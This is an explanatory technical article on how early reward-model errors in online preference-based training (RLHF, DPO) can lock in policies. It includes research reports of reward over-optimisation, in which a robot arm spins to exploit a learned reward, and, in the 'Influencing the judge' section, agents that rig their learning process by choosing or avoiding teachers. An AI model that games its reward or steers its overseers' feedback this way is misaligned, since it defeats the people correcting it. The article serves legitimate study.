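# Path dependence from early reward model errors in online preference-based training

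## How a policy, a reward model and human comparisons train one another

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and learns to favour behaviour that scores highly. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but very hard for a robot that should walk naturally or a language model that should give helpful answers. Most people can still look at two attempts at such a task and pick the better one. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), people, or a program standing in for them, compare pairs of behaviours. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from these comparisons to score behaviour, and the *policy*, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, trains on those scores. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

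In online preference-based training, people continue to compare examples of the current policy's behaviour as it learns. Early on, the reward model has few labels and gets some things wrong. The policy learns from these errors, which then influence what behaviour it produces for people to judge next. If later judgements don't correct the effects, the final policy depends on accidents of its early training, which is called path dependence.

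### Once round the loop

Researchers had trained systems on human rankings for some years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the idea work with deep neural networks. Human judges compared video clips one to two seconds long, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour's work. Label budgets in simulated control are still of that order of magnitude. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested budgets starting at 150 labels on robot-arm tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used 500 labels for the Walker Walk task and 1,000 for a four-legged robot.

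Walker Walk makes a convenient example. A two-legged figure in a physics simulator has to learn to walk. The experimenters have the true reward, which rises with an upright torso and forward speed, but they hide it from the learner and let a scripted judge use it to answer comparisons. Cao and colleagues asked for 50 comparisons every 20,000 simulation steps, ten times over. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

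1. The policy moves the walker, and the program stores each state and action in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience from which the policy keeps learning.
2. The program cuts short segments out of the buffer and pairs them up, at random or by one of many selection rules. Each pair is a *query*.
3. The judge marks the better segment of each pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far, then goes back through the buffer and rescores the old experience.
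5. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the rescored buffer, and the walker moves again.

The rescoring in step 4 comes from PEBBLE, an algorithm on which much later work builds. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for PbRL, explains that without rescoring, the policy would learn from a mixture of scores given by successive older reward models, and training can become unstable. Rescoring therefore removes one direct trace of an early error, the old scores, but it cannot add missing experience. If the first reward model favoured shuffling, the buffer fills with shuffling, and rescoring it does not produce examples of striding. Between the first and second sessions, the walker takes 20,000 steps under a reward model trained on 50 labels, a tenth of what it will eventually get.

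### From comparisons to a reward

A judge's answer is a single bit, while the policy needs numbers to train on. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to two segments, summed over their steps. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_0}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_0)}}.$$

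Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

$$L=-\sum \big( y\log P+(1-y)\log(1-P)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge preferred the first segment and 0 if the judge preferred the second. Confident predictions that turn out wrong cost a lot, and confident predictions that turn out right cost almost nothing.

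Suppose the reward model gives a stride a total of 3 and a shuffle a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the stride is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the judge agrees and 1.31 if not. If the totals were 103 and 102 instead, the difference, probability and losses would all be the same, so the two reward models couldn't be distinguished with any number of labels. This ambiguity is harmless as long as all episodes have the same length, because the added reward raises every policy's score equally.

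A variant of the same case can do harm. If the judge has compared strides only with shuffles, and one kind of hop only with another, the two hops could score 5 and 4, or −5 and −6, and the loss would be the same. The labels rank gaits only within each family, so whether hopping scores above walking depends on how the network happens to generalise. In ranking models generally, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the comparisons connect the items, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) also points out that a label covering a whole episode carries no direct information about the individual steps.

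Most systems fit several reward models at once, called a *reward ensemble*. Christiano et al. and Cao et al. both used three networks. In Christiano et al.'s 2017 version, each network trains on its own random resample of the labels, and the reward is the average of their outputs. Where the networks disagree, the labels probably don't determine the reward, so the spread gives a rough measure of uncertainty. It is rough because all the networks learn from the same pool of comparisons, and if that pool is misleading, they can agree on a wrong answer.

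### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Language-model training adds a component that simulated control mostly does without. Here a prompt $x$ takes the place of the robot's state and a response $y$ the place of its action. Training starts from a model that already writes passable answers, typically because it has learned to imitate human-written ones. A frozen copy of that model is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

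$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departure. Liu and colleagues give the usual motive: with an imperfect reward model, an unpenalised policy may drift away and exploit the model's weaknesses.

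This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Take a prompt with two possible answers, a good one to which the reference policy gives 1% and an ordinary one with 99%, and let the reward model score the good one higher by 1. With $\beta=1$ the good answer rises to about 2.7%. With $\beta=0.1$ it rises above 99%.

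If the reward model instead ranks the two answers backwards, the good answer still turns up about once in 270 samples with $\beta=1$, but only about once in two million with $\beta=0.1$. At that rate, a judge who sees only the policy's own answers will almost certainly never see it. A small $\beta$ lets the policy improve quickly when the reward is correct, but it can also make a good answer too rare to be compared when the reward is wrong.

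*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model by running the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ it is

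$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO still contains a reward model in disguise, since the log-ratio does the scoring. An early error can therefore occur in DPO too, and it sits directly in the policy's probabilities.

### Offline data, online data and exploration

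*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of collecting comparisons. In the offline setting, a judge labels pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, and no more pairs are collected after that. In the online setting, training proceeds in rounds. The current policy produces two responses to a prompt, the judge ranks them, the pair joins the dataset, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. Online DPO is DPO repeated in this way.

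Offline data are limited by their *coverage*, which is how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the behaviours whose reward the learner needs to know. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that good responses absent from a fixed dataset contribute no learning signal. An online policy can move towards such responses and produce them for judgement. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that reward models did poorly when all the queries came from the start of training.

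In online training, the reward model's estimates influence which behavior gets labeled next, whereas a fixed dataset stays the same whatever the reward model gets wrong. The effect of an error depends on its direction. If the reward model overrates a clumsy gait, the policy adopts that gait, clips of it fill the buffer, and the judge can reject it. If the reward model underrates a good gait, the policy avoids it, and the judge may have no clips of it to evaluate.

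*Exploration* means trying behaviour that does not currently look best, in order to learn about it. Some exploration is accidental, because most policies act somewhat randomly. Christiano and colleagues added a small bonus for randomness, partly because their reward kept changing while the policy trained. Xie and colleagues use the term passive exploration for online training that samples from the current policy and has no mechanism to encourage novelty. Deliberate exploration rewards the policy for novelty. Ni and colleagues give a robot a bonus for reaching states that it has rarely visited and that resemble ones the judge has preferred, and they let the bonus fade as training goes on.

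In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the robot plans ahead with a learned simulator and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Over ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate during training was 62.6% without bonuses, 69.3% with them, and 76.1% when the system also used a different method to pick its queries. The exploration bonuses and the change in query selection each contributed about half of the total gain.

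The standard measure of what all this costs is *regret*, the total reward lost by comparison with the best policy over the whole of training:

$$\text{Regret}(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_n)\big),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected true reward per episode, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\pi_n$ the policy in episode $n$. Suppose the best gait earns 900 per episode and a shuffle earns 600. A walker that shuffles for 100 episodes and then switches to the best gait has a regret of 30,000, and the figure stays there. A walker that shuffles for ever adds 300 with every episode. This is why theorists look for *sublinear* regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Nabail and colleagues prove such a bound for an idealised version of their method. The proof assumes a perfect planner and well-calibrated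 estimates of uncertainty, and they concede that ensembles of neural networks may not satisfy the second assumption.

### Why a reward model with few labels is wrong

Before the first label arrives, the reward network scores behaviours using randomly chosen starting weights. These scores still rank some behaviours above others, so a policy trained on them will learn behaviour that nobody asked for. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. They said this was to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". None of the paper's experiments tests that step separately, so the remark is better evidence that they worried about this outcome than that it occurs.

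The first labels also provide little information. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robotics comparisons from an untrained policy, and an untrained walker twitches and falls over. As Lee and colleagues observe, random behaviour covers few states and lacks coherence, so the queries resemble one another and the judge can convey little by answering them. PEBBLE therefore first trains the policy, without a reward model, to visit as wide a range of states as it can.

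Some labels are wrong because people misread clips, get tired, or have to choose between clips that seem equally good. Ni and colleagues mention that an uncertain reward model may select segments in which the robot barely moves, which people can easily mislabel. Christiano and colleagues modelled the human judge as answering at random 10% of the time. When Lee and colleagues gave a simulated judge a 10% chance of flipping its answer, the two leading algorithms of the time often performed badly. The damage varies a good deal with the method and the data. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), error rates of up to 20% reduced some methods' performance by as much as 73% on particular datasets.

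Label noise does more harm when there are few labels. At a 10% error rate, about five of the walker's first 50 labels will be wrong. If only one of those 50 pairs compares a stride with a shuffle, there is a one in ten chance that the only evidence about strides is wrong. With ten such pairs and independent errors, the chance that most of their labels are wrong is about one in 7,000.

Correct labels can also produce a wrong reward model, because many reward functions fit the same labels. In the walker's first session, the better segment of a pair will often show both a more upright torso and more forward speed. A reward for height alone or for speed alone would fit those labels, but the first would teach the walker to stand still and the second might teach it to throw itself forwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts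 and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, but that it does not matter if all the reward functions that fit would lead to the same policy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that if the judge sees everything relevant and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probabilities for all possible pairs determine the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Under these conditions, harmful ambiguity comes from having too few labels or from pairs that are never shown to a judge. Collecting more labels fixes the first problem, but it fixes the second only if the new labels cover the missing behaviour.

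Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward models that failed despite having many labels. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from in front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth correlated with success just as the true distance did. The reward model learned the signed distance, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head better than a spoon in the mouth. It still predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

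Features that merely accompany good behaviour are therefore a problem at any budget, and a small budget makes a counterexample less likely. The feeding result also shows that test accuracy proves little when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

Training the policy makes these errors matter more, because it pushes behaviour towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be well outside the data. In another task in Tien and colleagues' study, a policy controlling a robot arm was meant to reach a target but learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The reward model gave this behaviour an average of 45.0, against 3.4 for a policy that had trained on the true reward and mostly reached the target. The spinning policy did worse on the true reward, averaging −42.7 against −5.6. The same reward model had been right on 96.6% of held-out pairs, including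 pairs with folded arms, which it had correctly scored lower. All the comparisons were collected before the policy started training, so no judge ever saw the arm spin. In an online loop, the next batch of queries would probably have included the spinning.

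## What counts as path dependence, and what does not

If a judge had seen the robot arm spinning and marked it down, later training might have removed all of the mistake's effects or only some of them. To find out which, we would need to compare training runs. We could copy the walker's first 50 labels, flip five answers in the copy, and train many walkers from each version with the same task, judge, algorithm and number of later labels. If the two groups end up with different policies on average, the early labels caused the difference, because nothing else differed at the start.

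The later queries must be free to differ between the groups. Only the rule for choosing and answering them stays fixed, since an early error does much of its work by changing which clips that rule picks out. Write $D$ and $D'$ for the two versions of the first $n$ labels, $\pi_T$ for the policy after $T$ further labels, and $J$ for its true return. The gap to measure is

$$\Delta(T)=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_T)\mid D]-\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_T)\mid D']\,\Big|,$$

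where the averages run over everything random that happens after the first $n$ labels.

The idea of path dependence comes from economics. David (*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, 1985) traced the standard keyboard layout to accidents of early typewriter history. Arthur (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989) showed how random early events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best one.

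Two urns from *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) illustrate the measurement. Each starts with one maroon and one brown ball. In the first urn, each drawn ball is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is forced to be maroon in one group of runs and brown in another, the expected share of maroon is two thirds in the first group and one third in the second, no matter how many draws follow. In the second urn, the added ball is the opposite colour. The gap between the groups is again a third after the first draw, but it falls to 1.5 percentage points after ten draws and about 0.02 percentage points after a hundred. Each draw depends on earlier draws in both urns, but the long-run composition depends on them only in the first urn.

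We can distinguish three kinds of effect in online training by how $\Delta(T)$ changes with $T$. The returns below are invented and assume a walker with 450 labels left after its first 50.

| Effect of the early error | Gap after 50 more labels | After 450 (budget ends) | After 5,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget-bound | 250 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Permanent lock-in | 250 | 240 | 240 | 240 |

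No finite experiment can show that an effect is permanent. A gap that has stayed flat for 5,000 labels might close at 50,000, so a claim of permanence has to rest on an argument about how the system collects data. Under a standard theorem that Page gives, a process's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started if the process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. A policy that keeps trying every option occasionally only loosely resembles such a process, because the pool of labels keeps growing and many schedules change the rules during training. Even where the theorem applies, Page notes that the process may take too long to settle for the prediction to be useful in practice.

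### Hard cases

Suppose the walker earns 900 whether it leads with the left leg or the right, and the first labels happen to make it favour one of them. The final policy depends on the early labels, but $\Delta(T)$ is zero. This is path dependence without loss, and detecting it requires comparing behaviour, for instance by counting how often each group leads with the left leg.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis call this case first-degree path dependence, as Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*. Much of their dispute with David was over whether the rival Dvorak keyboard is much faster than QWERTY, which is a different question from whether chance picked the winner. They cited studies putting Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. In preference training too, whether the early labels mattered and whether they did harm are separate questions.

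Suppose a walker would recover after 800 labels, but the experimenters stop at 500. They get a bad gait, just as they would with permanent lock-in, but they could fix it with 300 more labels, without changing how the system collects them. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the same effect would be transient. A claim that a policy is "stuck" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the label budget.

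A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that the policy has no reason to choose. Suppose it scores falling backwards at 300 when the true value is 50. Once the walker can stride for 900, training won't favour falling, so the error is harmless. The same error could matter earlier, when the walker's best shuffle scores only 250, because the reward model then scores falling higher than anything the walker can do.

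Some differences between reward functions don't affect the best policy at any stage. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) discusses a standard example, potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to states with a higher "potential" and subtracts it for moving back. Shaping still shifts the value of each state, so it can bias an algorithm that uses those values for something other than choosing actions.

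Finally, a reward model might have only the height of the torso as input. It cannot represent forward speed, so every walker learns to stand still, whatever its first labels were. This failure isn't path dependence, because no change to the early labels would have improved the result. But a limited reward model and path dependence can occur together, because a model that cannot fit all behaviour will fit whatever behaviour the data contain, and early labels influence which behaviour that is.

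### Failures that look similar

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when a policy is optimised so strongly against an imperfect reward model that its true performance gets worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes synthetic experiments in which the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model, used as a proxy for the truth, had started to fall. Researchers can test for over-optimisation by freezing the reward model and continuing to train the policy. If true return rises and then falls regardless of which labels came first, the problem is over-optimisation. Path dependence would appear as a gap in true return between runs with different early labels after equal amounts of policy training. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm is a case of over-optimisation. It would also be a case of path dependence if an online run kept spinning while runs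 with other early labels learned to reach the target.

Label noise needs a different check, because a wrong label does some harm whenever it arrives. One option is to move the same five wrong labels from the first 50 to labels 201 to 250. If the damage is about the same, their timing doesn't matter much. Another is to correct the five labels halfway through, refit the reward model and continue training. Harm that came only from the wrong labels should then fade as the policy trains on the corrected reward. A path-dependent effect can persist after the correction, because the replay buffer and the later queries still reflect the earlier mistake.

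Judges also make systematic errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones, along with "annotator drift", where people's standards change over time. A bias in all the labels would remain after changing the first 50, so the intervention would produce little or no gap even though the final policy is wrong. Drift is a harder problem because it violates the condition that both groups have the same judge. If people label one group's clips in March and the other's in June, drift alone could produce a gap.

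Adding clips of good striding to the queries can test for misspecification. A walker that was stuck for lack of evidence should then improve, unless its networks have become hard to retrain. A reward model whose only input is torso height will not improve however many strides the judge approves, but adding speed as an input would help.

Two runs with identical early labels can still end far apart because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's initial network weights and random choices. Suppose we compare two groups of runs, and returns within each group have a standard deviation of 150. With five runs per group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 95, so a gap of 100 would be weak evidence of a real difference. With 50 runs per group, the standard error falls to 30. Seeds can also cause path dependence, since random initial weights affect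 the reward model's early estimates. Researchers have studied this directly in experiments on simulated robots.

Training runs with different seeds can agree and still be path dependent. Puffert reproduces a variant of Arthur's model that illustrates this. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by one for every ten previous adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains three for every ten. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose the higher payoff, so everyone picks A and every run is the same. But if the first 30 adopters had taken B, the next one would have gotten 13 from B and only 10 from A, and everyone after that would have picked B, which has the higher payoff in the long run. Likewise, if every training run starts from the same misleading labels, all of them may end in the same bad policy, and only changing those labels would reveal the cause.

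### Data that depend on the reward model

The usual training loss for a reward model, given in the previous section, treats the labelled pairs as a fixed dataset. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object that in online training they aren't fixed: the reward model determines the policy, and the policy produces the pairs. They write this down as a *bilevel* problem, meaning one optimisation problem nested inside another. Let $\nu$ be the parameters of the reward model and $\theta$ those of the policy. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward,

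$$\theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The outer problem is to predict the judge's answers on the behaviour that results,

$$\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[U_\nu\big],$$

where $U_\nu$ is the usual loss for a single labelled pair with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The parameters $\nu$ appear twice in the outer problem, in the reward model's prediction and in the distribution of the clips. Differentiating therefore gives two terms:

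$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu U_\nu\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[U_\nu\sum_h\nabla_\nu\log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a_h\mid s_h)\Big],$$

with the sum taken over the steps of both clips. The usual method keeps only the first term, which improves predictions on the clips at hand. The second accounts for the fact that a change in the reward model changes the next policy and so the next clips.

Based on the formula, we can refine the intervention test by rerunning both groups with the same later comparisons, taken from a third source, so that the later data can't depend on $\nu$. If the gap disappears, the early error was acting through data collection. If it remains, the cause must be something the runs retain from early training, such as the early labels or the state of their networks.

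Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, includes the missing term. On simulated walking, door-opening and button-pressing tasks, it approached the performance of a policy trained on the true reward with up to 63% fewer samples. After half a million steps, its policy could open the door, while a PEBBLE policy was stuck. These results, averaged over five seeds, suggest that ignoring the dependence hurts performance. They don't show that early errors persist, because nobody varied the early labels and any of the three effects could leave a policy stuck at half a million steps.

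The accompanying theorem also allows for path dependence. It guarantees that A-PARL approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward parameters no longer improve the objective. There can be several such points, and which one a run approaches may depend on where it started. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and a unique best policy for each reward. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that methods of this type need a better-behaved inner problem than reinforcement learning usually provides. They replace the nested problem with a penalty on the policy for falling short of the best achievable learned reward.

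Including the second term isn't the same as exploring. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the corresponding term for language models, which multiplies the loss on a set of responses by the gradient of their log-probabilities. Minimising the loss therefore makes responses with above-average loss rarer. The bilevel objective measures how well the reward model predicts the judge's verdicts on the behaviour it leads to, not whether that behaviour is good. If verdicts on shuffles are easy to predict and those on strides are hard, the objective can improve simply because the walker shuffles more.

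Research on *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they later learn from, shows that early errors have no lasting effect if the data react weakly enough to the model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a *stable point* as a model with the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. According to a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if $\varepsilon<\gamma/L$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ now stands for how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $L$ for how fast the gradient of the loss can change.

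Preference training can easily violate this. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, and the first answer's estimated reward goes from 0.1 below the second's to 0.1 above it. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 1, the probability of the first answer rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. With $\beta=0.01$, it rises from about one in 22,000 to near certainty. Neural networks also lack the neatly curved loss that the theorem assumes. Another difference may favour stability. The theorem describes retraining only on fresh data from the latest model, but preference systems usually keep their old labels, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that accumulating real data can stabilise feedback loops of this general kind.

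A training loop with a unique stable point could bring every run to the same mediocre gait without any path dependence. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) stresses that a stable model need not be the best model once you account for its effect on the data.

### Influencing the judge

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a different risk, that an agent might change what its teacher tells it. The agent maximises the reward function it will have learned by the end, so it can gain by influencing what it learns towards a reward that is easy to earn.

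Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*: the agent's policy $\pi$ changes the average reward function it can expect to learn. In an *unriggable* process,

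$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[e(h)\big]\ \text{is the same for every policy } \pi,$$

where $h$ is the full history of actions and observations and $e(h)$ the average reward function learned from it.

Suppose instead that the parents always agree, and the child merely doesn't know on what. Asking either one then reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

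$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the child cannot change the average by choosing whom to ask. But if the two parents would give different answers, that choice still determines what the child learns.

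Unriggability alone gives little protection. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent will play white or black, and the agent should try to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does best to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

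Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. By staying uncertain, it had an expected reward of 4.9, but it earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. They propose making the reward depend on what the teacher would have said if the agent had followed a default policy, because the agent's real actions cannot change that answer.

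Ordinary online preference training gives the policy less incentive to interfere, because at each stage the policy maximises the current reward model, and its objective has no term for how later labels will change that model. But a fitted reward model can still be riggable under the formal definition, even if the judge is completely honest, because the reward it is expected to learn depends on the clips the policy supplies.

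Lock-in doesn't require a riggable process. Suppose a walker knows that shuffling earns 600 and believes that striding earns either 900 or 300, each with probability one half. The judge compares one stride with one shuffle and answers correctly 90% of the time. If the judge favours the shuffle, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that striding earns 900 to 10%, and the expected value of striding becomes 360. If the judge favours the stride, the expected value becomes 840. Before the judge answers, these values average 600, the walker's initial estimate, as they must in an unriggable process. The process is also uninfluenceable, because the value of striding is a fact about the simulator that the walker can't alter.

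Suppose that striding earns 900 and the judge gets that one comparison wrong. A walker that always picks the gait with the higher expected value will shuffle in every episode. If that label were correct and nothing else changed, it would stride in every episode. The gap of 300 never closes, even if the judge makes no further mistakes, because the walker that shuffles never produces another stride to compare.

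## When a wrong reward estimate is never corrected

A policy tries the gaits that its reward model overrates, which gives the judge a chance to mark them down, but it avoids the gaits that the reward model underrates. Suppose the reward model correctly scores shuffling at 600 but scores striding at 300 when its true reward is 900. The walker shuffles, and the judge's feedback on shuffling gives no information about the reward for striding.

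An underestimate has this effect only if it changes which gait ranks first. If the reward model scored striding at 700 instead of 300, striding would still score higher than shuffling, the walker would stride, and new labels could raise the score to 900.

Overestimates are harder to correct with comparisons than with numerical rewards. Suppose the reward model scores hopping at 1,000 when its true reward is 400. A walker that received the true reward would hop, get 400, and have evidence that 1,000 was wrong. A comparison only shows which of two clips is better. If every query pairs a hop with a fall, the judge will correctly prefer the hop, and the score of 1,000 won't be corrected. Comparisons can reveal the error only if the judge sees a hop next to something better.

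The theoretical analysis in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the same limit. In each round, the learner produces two trajectories and a judge picks one. Regret counts the reward of both trajectories, but the learner gets information only from the difference between them. In a deterministic environment, a learner that has settled on one behaviour produces the same trajectory twice, so the difference is zero and the learner gains no information, whether or not that behaviour is the best one.

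### Small errors where the policy goes

A reward model can be very accurate on everything the policy does and still keep the policy away from something better. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a method for learning from unreliable labels, prove a bound that helps to show why. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $\delta$ an upper limit on the average gap between them over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits. Let $\hat Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $Q_*^\pi(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward, learned and true, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Then

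$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big|\hat Q^\pi(s,a)-Q_*^\pi(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound on the average value error is the sum of the average reward error $\delta$ over all future steps, discounted by $\gamma$, which is $\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the average value error is at most 2. The proof assumes that the distribution of visited states stays the same from one step to the next, which fits a steady gait better than the start of an episode.

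Both averages cover only what $\pi$ does. If the walker always shuffles and the reward model scores shuffling accurately, $\delta$ is zero and so is the bound, even if the reward model gives striding 300 instead of the correct 900. The reward model's error on fresh clips can therefore keep falling in a run that is stuck.

With the RIME algorithm, a wrong reward model can also go uncorrected even when the right labels arrive. To guard against careless judges, RIME drops labels to which the current reward model gives a low probability, and it reverses the least likely ones. When the reward model is wrong, the labels that could correct it often have a low predicted probability, so the filter may drop or reverse them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that filters of this kind accumulate errors from wrong selections. They make the filter more lenient early on, and before any labels arrive, they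 train the reward model to score unfamiliar states highly so that it doesn't start from random weights.

### Sellers who stop learning

Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. They often describe it as a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions, or "arms", and sees the reward for that action only. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this model to a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts Rothschild's finding that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand. Because that seller values later profits less than present ones, another experiment may at some point cost more than it is worth. In 1984, McLennan extended the result from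 a fixed list of prices to a continuous range.

Harrison and colleagues study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under curve A and $0.8-0.3p$ under curve B. The best price is 0.78 if A is true and 1.33 if B is true. For each customer, the seller charges the price with the highest expected revenue under current beliefs, sees whether the customer buys, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The seller never chooses a price in order to learn which curve is true.

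At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 50% under both curves, so the customer's decision gives no information about which curve is true. The seller charges this price when they think curve B has a two-thirds probability of being true. As the seller's belief approaches two thirds, the price approaches 1 and each sale becomes less informative. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand curves the belief can't jump past two thirds. From their formulas, a seller who starts with a 50% belief in B always gets stuck if B is true, and gets stuck half the time if A is true. Charging 1 forever costs about 6% of the best possible revenue under B and 8% under A.

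The same greedy rule works well with a different pair of demand curves. In the paper's second example, the two curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95. As the seller's belief passes 54%, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price. The seller then learns the truth exponentially fast, and the total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive. Whether the greedy rule causes lock-in therefore depends on whether the actions it favors are informative.

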